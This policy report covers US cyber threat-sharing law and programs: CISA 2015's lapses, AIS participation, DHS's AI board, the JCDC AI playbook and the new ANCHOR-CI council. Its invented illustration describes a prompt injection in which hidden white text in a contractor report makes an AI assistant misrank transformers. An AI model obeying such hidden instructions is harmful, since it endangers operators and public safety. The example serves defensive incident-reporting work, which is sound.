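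The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General has audited the service repeatedly. The yearly figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The last column also includes defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
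| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 150 in 2021, while the number of indicators held up for another year and then collapsed. The two declines seem to have had partly different causes.

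The number of indicators collapsed mainly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million of them, stopped sharing them. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, which covers the inspector general's 2024 audit, the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. The audit did not name the agency, and CISA did not answer The Record's questions about why the agency had stopped.

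The 2024 audit attributed the loss of participants to CISA's failure to recruit and keep them. CISA paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation. It planned an online marketplace to advertise the service but never launched it, and it dropped an outreach guide partly because its information on participants was inaccurate. At least one major organization learned about AIS only through its own research. The pause cannot explain most of the decline, however, because participation fell most steeply in 2021, before the pause began.

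The information may also not have been useful enough. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had already found that CISA made limited progress in improving its quality in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing. A company that receives millions of addresses without being told how they relate to its sector may decide the feed is not worth maintaining.

The 2024 recovery in indicators depended largely on one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal one. It added more than 4 million to each, while everyone else supplied little more than 2 million in total. If that company leaves, the total could collapse as it did in 2022.

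The benefits of AIS are hard to measure. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private organizations. They found AIS useful, but organizations that reply are probably more interested in the service than those that don't. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024. That could be good value if a few of them are ISACs that protect thousands of members, but counts of participants and indicators don't measure how many attacks anyone has stopped.

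CISA began a new recruitment strategy in September 2024 and plans to make AIS part of a broader platform that also carries commercial threat feeds. When the inspector general asked what would happen to AIS if the Act expired, program officials had only an outline that senior leaders had not approved. CISA then said it had no near-term plans to close AIS and promised to evaluate the service's costs and benefits by June 30, 2026.

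A joint review by seven federal inspectors general was more positive about sharing as a whole. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) concluded that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. Agencies also used email, written reports, websites and meetings, so the AIS figures understate how much information they shared. Two of the seven agencies did not use AIS to receive indicators: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Treasury, which is the financial sector's lead agency.

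### Lapses and extensions

The Act's original expiry date was September 30, 2025. Since then its history has been as follows:

- **September 30, 2025:** The Act lapsed for the first time, and companies went without its protections for more than six weeks.
- **November 12, 2025:** The bill that reopened the federal government after a shutdown revived the Act through January 30, 2026, as Inside Privacy reported.
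- **January 30, 2026:** The Act lapsed again, this time for a few days.
- **February 3, 2026:** President Trump signed a spending law that renewed it until September 30, 2026. The renewal reached back to the first lapse, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).
- **September 2, 2026:** Public Law 119-103, another stopgap, moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026.
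- **December 8, 2026:** House lawmakers introduced a bill to fund the government through March 19, 2027, which would also extend the Act. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported on the bill, which both chambers would still have to pass by December 11 to prevent another lapse.

The retroactive renewal helped companies that had shared information during the gap, but nobody could have counted on it in October 2025. Information shared before a lapse keeps its protection, but a company's lawyers cannot be sure whether information shared after one will be protected. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) observed that the repeated renewals and lapses make it hard to plan lawful sharing for the long term.

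### Did sharing fall?

Before the first lapse, supporters of the Act predicted a steep drop in the flow of threat information. One congressional staffer put it at "maybe an 80 to 90 percent reduction", a figure that CNAS repeated in March 2026. Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported that during the lapse, officials, executives and experts worried that the government might be receiving fewer reports from businesses afraid of the legal risk. Neither the prediction nor the worry is a measurement of the lapse's effect.

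The best evidence so far points to a smaller effect. In October 2026 Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. His view carries some weight because he runs a sharing organization and supports renewal, so he has reason to notice and report a decline. He also co-wrote the CNAS article, which predicted that sharing would decline sharply without the Act.

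His remarks do not show that the Act is unnecessary. It was in force for most of the year he described, and companies could expect Congress to revive it, so they had little reason to dismantle arrangements that had taken years to build. A permanent expiry might have a much larger effect. His members are also already committed to sharing, whereas the Act may matter most to a utility deciding whether to make its first report.

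Any decline in the information operators received in 2026 is hard to trace to one cause, because budget cuts may also have reduced it. Daniel said that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that NIST now added context to only a subset of published vulnerabilities, and he blamed lower staffing and funding for both.

### Who objects, and to what

In 2015 critics objected mainly on privacy grounds, fearing that companies would hand the government large amounts of personal information and that agencies would use it for purposes unrelated to cybersecurity. The Act does let agencies use shared indicators to respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

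The record since then is reassuring. In their joint review for 2023 and 2024, the inspectors general found no case of an agency sharing unrelated personal information and no known adverse effects on privacy. Such effects could have gone unnoticed, however, because a person whose name passes from a company to an agency will seldom find out. AI could also strengthen the old privacy objection. An internet address reveals little about a person, but an AI developer's evidence of misuse may be a long conversation in which the user also mentions a job, an illness or a family. Removing such unrelated details takes more judgment than deleting a name from a log.

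Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal over a different complaint. He wants an amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and has criticized CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the Act with the agency. Peters has a point, because the Act concerns threat indicators, not officials' contacts with social media platforms. But many senators want the Act renewed, which gives Paul leverage for an amendment they might otherwise ignore. According to CNAS, he has also tried to remove the Act's liability protections.

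Long-term renewal otherwise has broad support. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill to extend the Act through 2035 with some changes, but the full House has not voted on it. Peters has two bipartisan bills that would also extend the Act through 2035, one with no other changes. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal, and its AI task force has discussed how operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to include an extension through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described the standoff at that point as more than a year old.

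Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. Matishak reports that Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's simple ten-year extension, is likely to replace him. A ten-year renewal without changes would settle the expiry date but could leave the AI questions open until 2035. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to write definitions for AI.

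## Homeland Security's AI board, exercises and playbook, 2024 and 2025

The 2015 Act protects companies that share threat indicators, but it does not bring AI developers and operators together. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to do that in two ways. It set up an AI Safety and Security Board, on which chief executives and other leaders advised the secretary, but the board lasted less than nine months. CISA also worked with security specialists on how to report an attack on an AI system, which led to a playbook that CISA still publishes. No public evidence shows that anyone has used the playbook in a real incident.

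### The AI Safety and Security Board

President Biden called for the board in Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and the department announced the board's members on April 26, 2024. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reprints the announcement. The board's initial tasks were to recommend ways to adopt AI safely in essential services and to create a forum where the department, operators and AI leaders could share information about AI's security risks. The board planned to meet every quarter, starting in May.

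Thirteen of the 22 members ran large companies, ten of them in technology:

| Group | Where the members came from |
|---|---|
| Heads of technology companies (10) | Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| Heads of other companies (3) | Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman, Occidental Petroleum |
| Civil rights, research and nonprofit groups (6) | Brookings Institution, Center for Democracy and Technology, Humane Intelligence, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Stanford's AI institute |
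| Public officials (3) | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, the White House science adviser |

The list included an airline and an oil company, but no chief executive of a water utility, power company, hospital or bank.

DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) gave the board a purely advisory role and made the secretary its non-voting chair, with the power to dismiss members at will. Because the subject matter was sensitive, the secretary exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory committees to meet in public and open their records. The exemption made sense for a forum on security risks, since executives are unlikely to describe their companies' weaknesses in front of reporters. But it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether members exchanged security information.

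Critics objected to the membership from the start. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, told ITPro he saw a conflict of interest, since developers of closed models could advise against open models on safety grounds and profit from the advice (*Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*). Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had deliberately left out social media companies, including Meta, then one of the most prominent providers of open models. The Stack noted that the board also lacked academic critics of the big technology companies, such as Timnit Gebru, who commented, "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement."

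Mayorkas replied that the board needed the people who were building the technology. He was right as far as sharing security information goes, since developers can see misuse of their own models. Their conflict of interest matters more for recommendations than for warnings, because a developer might slant advice about open models in its own favor but gains little by hiding an attacker's address. The members' seniority was a bigger weakness for an information-sharing forum, since a chief executive can commit a company to sharing but does not read its logs.

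### The framework of November 2024

The board's main public product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which DHS published in November 2024. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as voluntary, with recommendations tailored to each kind of organization involved. It covers cloud and computing providers, AI developers, operators, civil society and the public sector, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*.

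Suppose a water utility buys a cloud-based model that recommends chlorine doses. Under the framework, the cloud provider should protect its data centers, control access and watch for suspicious activity. The developer should design the model with security in mind and test it for dangerous failures. The utility should maintain its own cyber defenses, monitor the model's performance and share the results with the developer. Civil society groups contribute to research and standards, and governments use laws and regulation to improve practice.

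If the dosing model drifts with no attacker involved, the utility should therefore tell the developer, which most sharing channels do not cover. At their first meeting, in May 2024, board members had identified companies' reluctance to share information as one of the problems to solve. The framework called for companies to share more, but it did not create a reporting channel, add legal protection or otherwise address the reasons for their reluctance.

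### How the board ended

On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). The AI board lost all its members, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day. In March the department formally closed a group of committees, including the AI board, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

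The memo did not name the AI board or criticize its work. Defenders of the dismissals treated them as a routine part of a change of administration. Representative Mark Green, then the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, told Nextgov that the new leadership should be able to decide the future of another dismissed panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had been investigating Chinese intrusions into telecommunications companies.

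In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), Senator Gary Peters accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss them with no replacements ready. A list attached to the letter shows that the AI board was easy to close because it was based on a presidential order, whereas Congress had created many of the department's other committees by law.

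### Two exercises with AI companies

CISA founded the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in 2021 to plan for and respond to cyberattacks together with companies, other agencies and foreign partners. In 2024 its AI group, JCDC.AI, ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency.

Microsoft hosted CISA's first AI cyber incident response exercise in Reston, Virginia, in June. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. The exercise dealt with incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of other systems that depend on it. It covered only incidents serious enough to disrupt the system's behavior and require someone to intervene.

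The AI company Scale AI hosted the second exercise, which tested a draft of the playbook. Participants included AI companies and critical infrastructure organizations that were adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The advisory board had few members from these groups. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises combined, so the second was probably larger.

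CISA published the aims of the exercises but not a list of what went wrong. It wanted to learn how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, what they need from one another, and where their response plans fall short. The playbook gives some indication of the gaps. It asks for details that an ordinary incident report may leave out, such as the version of the model, the prompt the attacker used and the other systems the model could reach. It also urges partners to share "early and often" because the cause of an AI failure can be hard to identify, so a company that waits until it understands an incident may warn others too late.

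### The playbook's checklist

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on January 14, 2025, six days before the change of administration. It is for organizations that develop, provide or use AI. Companies in the collaborative can use it to share routine information, such as news of malicious activity and trends, and to report specific incidents or vulnerabilities. Others can also email the collaborative. Participation is voluntary, and the agency accepts incomplete reports.

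CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a checklist with nine headings. The following case is invented, but the headings are real.

A regional power company uses an AI assistant to read contractors' inspection reports and rank transformers by how urgently they need repair. An attacker logs in with a contractor's stolen password and uploads a report with an instruction in hidden white text to rate every transformer at one substation as healthy. A few days later, an engineer notices that a transformer with a rising oil temperature is at the bottom of the list. She opens the report, selects the whole page and finds the instruction.

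| Heading | What the company could report |
|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed attack on one of its own AI tools, which its own staff discovered |
| How it was first detected | An engineer questioned the ranking; time of the upload, the internet address it came from and the file's digital fingerprint |
| System and network vulnerabilities | The assistant obeys instructions hidden in documents; the contractors' website requires only a password |
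| Affected AI systems | The model's name and version, its developer, and the vendor's platform |
| Affected users or victims | The power company and the contractor; the assistant also had access to the system that schedules repair crews |
| Broader impacts | Three late inspections and no power cuts; other customers of the vendor may be exposed |
| Mitigations | Staff have turned the assistant off and gone back to last month's list; the vendor is testing a filter for hidden text |
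| Attribution | Attacker unknown; the technique is prompt injection |
| Technical data and analysis | The hidden text, together with the ranking it produced |

The power company could not complete the whole checklist alone, because CISA also asks about the affected AI system's architecture and training data, which the vendor or developer is more likely to know. The vendor can also see whether the same text has appeared in other customers' documents, so a second report from the vendor might be more useful than a more detailed one from the power company.

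The checklist asks for the attacker's prompt, in this case the hidden text, and the model's response. Partners normally send the checklist by email, but CISA wants demonstrations of a flaw that are not yet public to go through its vulnerability reporting page. The hidden text is such a demonstration, because anyone who reads it could try it on the vendor's other customers. An engineer filling in the checklist in a hurry might easily email it.

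The fact sheet also excludes AI safety from the playbook's scope, including risks to human life, health, property and the environment. The power company could still report the attack, because it is a cybersecurity incident. But if the neglected transformer were at risk of catching fire, the company would have to deal with that danger through its own emergency procedures. If a model underestimated the wear on transformers without being attacked, the error would probably fall outside the playbook. Under the board's framework, the power company should still have told the developer.

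### What happens to a report, and what protects it

CISA combines a report with other information, checks it, removes identifying details and adds context. It then decides what to do, which in the power company's case might be to warn the vendor's other customers, circulate the attacker's address through the electricity sector, or work with partners to disrupt the attacker's servers. It follows the report's Traffic Light Protocol label when it passes information on. The fact sheet sets no deadline for any of these steps.

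The playbook relies on the 2015 Act to protect the sender. CISA says the Act covers AI-related information only if it qualifies as a threat indicator or a defensive measure. The hidden text and the internet address should qualify as indicators, and the vendor's filter as a defensive measure. The late inspections and the switch to last month's list are less clearly either one. A completed checklist would therefore mix protected and possibly unprotected information, and the company's lawyers might well shorten it before anyone sent it.

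They would also want to know whether the collaborative's email address counts as part of the official reporting process that the Act's immunity generally requires. The playbook could not add any protection of its own, so it relied on the Act, which has lapsed twice since.

### What the sector risk assessments left out

The same executive order that created the board also required federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in every critical infrastructure sector within 90 days, and then every year. These assessments were meant to show which dangers deserved attention first, whereas operators and AI developers report individual attacks. By January 2024, nine agencies had submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections.

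The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the assessments with six steps that it drew from federal guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that none of the 17 had completed all six:

| Step | Assessments that completed it | What the others lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | Details such as sources |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 | Nothing |
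| Identify the risks | 0 | In all but one, how likely each risk was |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | A measure that combined likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One assessment had none |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

The missing likelihoods matter because an operator with a limited budget has to choose which risks to address. Suppose a water utility can afford to deal with only one of two risks this year. An attack that corrupts its dosing model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year and could cause $20 million in harm. A drifting maintenance model has a 1 in 5 chance each year of ruining $300,000 worth of pumps. The attack would do more harm if it happened, but its average cost is $10,000 a year, compared with $60,000 for the drifting model. The utility might still protect the dosing model first because bad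 water can kill people, but knowing the likelihoods would let it weigh that danger against the difference in average cost.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data on how their sectors used AI. CISA officials added that there was little historical experience to draw on. These are fair reasons for not giving exact probabilities, but even a rough scale from rare to frequent would separate the two risks in the example. The department's first guidance also had not asked for likelihoods.

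CISA improved its template in August 2024 by adding percentages or rankings and a way to match protective measures to particular uses of AI. According to GAO, the template still did not fully address likelihood, and CISA officials acknowledged that the board's framework did not cover likelihood either. GAO recommended that the department quickly fix its guidance and share it with all nine agencies. The department agreed and aimed to finish by March 31, 2025.

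The recommendation was still open in February 2026, and the department's target had moved to March 31, 2027, two years later than first planned. The department told GAO that, because of a March 2025 executive order, it had paused work under a Biden-era memorandum on critical infrastructure while the government reviewed its policies. It did not expect final guidance from that review until June 2026, and agencies would then need more time to act on it. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. The revocation ended the order's requirement for new assessments each year.

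CISA looked for patterns across the assessments, and DHS used that analysis to write safety and security guidelines for operators, which it published in April 2024. Operators could learn from them what might go wrong with AI and how to prepare, but the assessments gave little basis for judging which problems were most likely.

### Whether anyone has used the playbook

The collaborative and its playbook outlasted the advisory board, although CISA has since lost many of its staff. Jen Easterly, who led the agency when it published the playbook, promised regular updates. An opinion article in CyberScoop, which praised the checklist and proposed additions, predicted revisions throughout the year. But the fact sheet on CISA's website still dates from January 14, 2025, and the agency still describes the playbook as unfinished on its page about the exercises.

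CISA has not published a count of reports that followed the checklist, or an example of a warning based on one. Anthropic worked with the authorities on the espionage campaign it discovered in September 2025, the kind of case the playbook was meant for, but no public information links that work to the playbook. This lack of public examples is weak evidence against the playbook, since companies report in confidence and CISA removes their names before passing information on. CISA may not know how well its sharing works either, since GAO found that it had not assessed the methods it uses to share threat information with critical infrastructure organizations.

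CISA and its partners defended the playbook mainly as preparation. In a CISA statement, Easterly called it "a major milestone" and stressed that practitioners had shaped it through the exercises. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, expected it to help companies develop faster defenses. Malcolm Harkins of HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, argued that no company could do the job alone. All three spoke on the day of publication, before there could be any results, and several of the companies that endorsed the playbook sell security products. CISA was more careful in its own notice, where it said the procedures could help "if adopted".

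It is still reasonable to argue that the playbook helps companies prepare. A power company that added the checklist to its emergency plans would know to save the attacker's prompt, record the model's version and find out what else the model could access. That would help the company's own investigation even if it never sent a report, so a count of reports would not show the benefit. CISA could show whether the playbook has helped anyone else, without naming any company, by publishing how many AI incident reports it receives each year and how many lead to a warning.

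## The replacement advisory council and the planned AI sharing center

In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) formally closed the AI board and shut down a much older forum, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). For almost twenty years, operators and federal agencies had used CIPAC to discuss security problems in private. DHS announced a successor, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026, but no public report shows that any of its councils has met. Since July 2025, the Trump administration has been planning an information sharing center for AI threats.

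### How CIPAC kept meetings private

DHS set up CIPAC in March 2006 for planning, coordination and operational work on protecting critical infrastructure, according to DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006). Each sector had a coordinating council of companies and trade associations and a matching council of government agencies. The coordinating councils chose their own members.

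These councils needed an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the open-meeting law that did not apply to the AI board either. The law also normally requires an agency to give public notice before it sets up an advisory group and to balance the members' points of view, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, a federal agency that studies government procedure.

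A water utility can call CISA to report a weak login on its pump controllers. But if ten utilities meet with CISA every month and jointly recommend what the government should do about those controllers, they could count as an advisory committee. They would then have to open their discussions to the public, including potential attackers.

Every homeland security secretary had exempted CIPAC from the law, as CISA noted after the council's charter was renewed for two years in September 2024. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official says the exemption let the councils meet quickly and without public notice, choose members for their expertise, and skip the law's rules on public records. The exemption did not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so a reporter could still request the minutes, and the agency would need another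 legal ground to refuse.

CIPAC had also started to discuss AI. CISA's *Cross-Sector Councils Leadership Meeting Agenda* (2024) lists a session on AI safety and security at a day-long meeting that September.

### Why DHS closed it, and what operators lost

Secretary Kristi Noem closed CIPAC along with many other advisory bodies. The administration gave little explanation at the time beyond vague statements that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats, Smart Cities Dive reported. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and now its acting director, gave reporters more detailed reasons in February 2026. He said that CIPAC's founders had not given it an explicit focus on cybersecurity and that some operators had no clear place in it, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

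His first reason is weak, because the councils discussed cybersecurity anyway, as the 2024 agenda shows. The second is better, because a flaw at one cloud company can affect hospitals, pipelines and banks at once, and CIPAC sorted companies by sector. The former CISA official adds that some councils rarely changed their members and that the quality of their advice varied. These are good reasons to reform CIPAC, but they do not explain why DHS closed it about 16 months before a replacement was ready.

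Operators felt blindsided, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. They could still work with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and similar centers at the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. But the 16 sector councils had lost their legal means of giving agencies joint advice.

Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, told a House hearing in April 2026 that industry leaders had canceled meetings as a result and refused to share a cyber working group's findings with the government. At an earlier House hearing, industry representatives had urged DHS to move ahead with the replacement council. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) identifies oil and natural gas as one sector that withheld such findings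 until DHS could restore legal protections.

Most of these accounts come from people who wanted CIPAC back, and nobody has published a count of the warnings that never arrived. The oil and gas example is still informative because it is specific. If the working group had found a weakness in a common type of valve controller, CISA might not have learned of it and so could not have warned water utilities that use the same controller.

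### How ANCHOR-CI works

The new body's full name is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure. It advises the secretary of homeland security through CISA's director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), a summary of the department's notice. The notice allows four types of council:

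| Council | What it is for | A possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | One critical infrastructure sector, with company and government councils as before | Water utilities and the agencies that oversee them |
| Cross-sector | Threats and dependencies that affect several sectors | Attacks that use AI |
| Industry | Industries that serve several sectors | Makers of operational technology |
| Regional | Risks in one part of the country | Hurricanes on the Gulf Coast |

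Operators, security organizations, all levels of government and companies in emerging industries can take part in ANCHOR-CI, according to AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*. DHS requires each council to include members of different sizes and from different places, and to make sure rural operators are represented. ANCHOR-CI runs for two years at first, and the secretary can renew it any number of times.

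The biggest change from CIPAC is who picks the members. A sector's lead agency can recommend people, but CISA's director approves and can remove them. FDD sees some advantages in this. CISA could assemble a group quickly when a new threat appears, without waiting for an industry to agree on its representatives, and could insist on including the companies whose failure would do the most damage.

But companies may speak less freely to an agency that controls their seats. A utility that thinks CISA's warnings arrive too late to be useful, for example, might hesitate to say so. Kelly Rae Murray, another former CISA official, raises the question of independence in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. She also notes that the DHS notice leaves out many of the rules in CIPAC's charter, such as those on ethics, meetings, membership lists and records, and she expects later bylaws to include them. Murray runs a nonprofit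 that coordinates companies across sectors, so she has a stake in how much of this work CISA takes over. FDD, which supports the new structure, has a similar concern and wants CISA to publish its membership criteria and let sectors nominate their own representatives.

Staff time may be the tightest limit. A power company with plants in three regions could reasonably join a sector council, three regional councils and a cross-sector council as well as its ISAC, while a small utility could hardly manage one council. CISA is short of staff too. Its Stakeholder Engagement Division runs ANCHOR-CI, according to the email security company Paubox. Montgomery cited press reports that CISA had cut the division's staff by as much as 95 percent in 2025, and said the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $58 million, or 65 percent, from the agency's work with outside partners.

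### What protects a company that speaks

Accounts of ANCHOR-CI's legal protections conflict. FDD says they are the same as CIPAC's. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) says ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections that had let companies share information without worrying about regulators, and Smart Cities Dive agrees. CyberScoop describes ANCHOR-CI's exemption from open-meeting law as a key difference between the two bodies, although CIPAC had the same exemption.

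The most likely explanation is that people mean different things by "legal protections". ANCHOR-CI's meetings are as private as CIPAC's were. CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) and HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* together show that DHS relied on the same section of the Homeland Security Act for both councils. That section lets the secretary close an advisory committee's meetings to the public. Closing a meeting does not by itself stop a customer from suing a utility or a regulator from fining it, and the critics have not publicly identified a CIPAC rule that did. The charter rules that Murray found missing, or nearly two decades without trouble, may have reassured company lawyers.

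Worry about legal exposure affects what people will say, whether or not it is legally justified. The 2015 Act protects a hospital that shares a malicious address. It probably does not protect a hospital executive who tells a council, possibly with regulators present, that the emergency generators would last only six hours, because that is a weakness in the hospital's planning and not a sign of an attack. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had relied on CIPAC's protections for such candid conversations, and that the government still had to deal with companies' legal exposure.

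### AI and the first five months

CISA can use ANCHOR-CI to discuss AI but does not have to, and DHS did not create an AI council at the launch. The former CISA official suggested AI threats as one possible subject for a cross-sector council. Murray pointed out that cloud providers, data center operators and advanced technology firms had no obvious place in the old system. CIPAC could put AI on an agenda, as it did in 2024, but it had no obvious place for the companies that build AI models either. An industry council would give those companies a place alongside the operators who use their models.

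AI does not seem to be a priority for CISA's partnerships so far. In February, Andersen gave operational technology and undersea cables as examples of topics for new working groups. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the agency's October plan mentions AI only briefly.

CISA must post an agenda for each ANCHOR-CI meeting, according to AFCEA, so outsiders should be able to see when the councils start work, if not what they discuss. Meanwhile, the agency has been talking to companies directly. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) describes how it chose about 100 of them. Officials listed the companies that matter most to the economy, public safety and defense, then compared the list with five to six years of intelligence on what foreign hackers seemed to value. Companies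 that appeared in both came first. If a port qualified, CISA would also talk to its power and telecommunications suppliers.

Andersen called the talks productive. They cover how a company would isolate its systems and recover after an attack, which is useful whether or not the attacker uses AI. But a list of the 100 most vital companies will leave out nearly all small utilities, which AI may have made newly attractive to criminals. ANCHOR-CI's rules on size and rural membership could bring some small utilities into councils once those councils exist.

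### The AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, to share information about AI security threats across the critical infrastructure sectors. The plan assigned DHS to lead the effort, working with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to use the center to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn operators about attacks such as autonomous malware or about vulnerabilities in AI models.

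Six months later, the center was still being planned. On February 3, 2026, Andersen said that agencies were circulating "a pre-decisional memo" with several options and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The agencies had not decided how to divide leadership between government and industry. Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already did themselves. He also feared that industry would later build a parallel group if the government got the design wrong.

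That question is harder for the AI-ISAC than for most such centers, because members normally found, fund and run an ISAC and so decide what to share and with whom. The AI-ISAC would be created by government order and would then have to persuade AI developers to treat it as their own. There is no public sign that the agencies have approved the memo or that the center has opened. The administration has also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, which may take over part of the center's work.

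### Does AI need its own center?

The information technology sector's ISAC (IT-ISAC) objected to the plan soon after its release. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argued that AI is one tool among many, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. It said that existing centers know their sectors, already discuss AI threats, and look at all the threats their members face, so they can tell members which to deal with first. It added that nothing stops the government from giving these centers intelligence about AI threats today.

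The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and attention. Its last point is still hard to answer. If CISA knows that a criminal group is using a model to break into pump controllers, it can tell the water sector's ISAC immediately, without waiting for a new center.

The comparison with phishing is weaker because no single company supplies phishing, so nobody has a record of who wrote the emails. An AI developer may have a record of each request an attacker made to its model, as Anthropic did in the 2025 espionage campaign. AI developers therefore have information to share that other companies lack. They also have a reason to share it with one another, because an attacker banned by one developer may open an account with another the same day.

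The space industry's ISAC shows that a center can serve companies outside the official sectors. Its chair, Visner (2026), told the House subcommittee that heard Montgomery that the ISAC has more than 120 members, who provide most of its funding, and agreements with several US agencies and foreign governments. Its members argue, much as AI companies might, that every other sector depends on their systems. Such a center can take years to build. The space ISAC opened its watch center in 2023, four years after it was founded.

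In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a government fusion center, an office that combines information from many organizations. Her main example is a dispute from June 2026. On June 12 the government forced Anthropic to take down its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over what the company called a narrow way around their safeguards. Anthropic restored access on June 30 after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went, without a shared set of facts.

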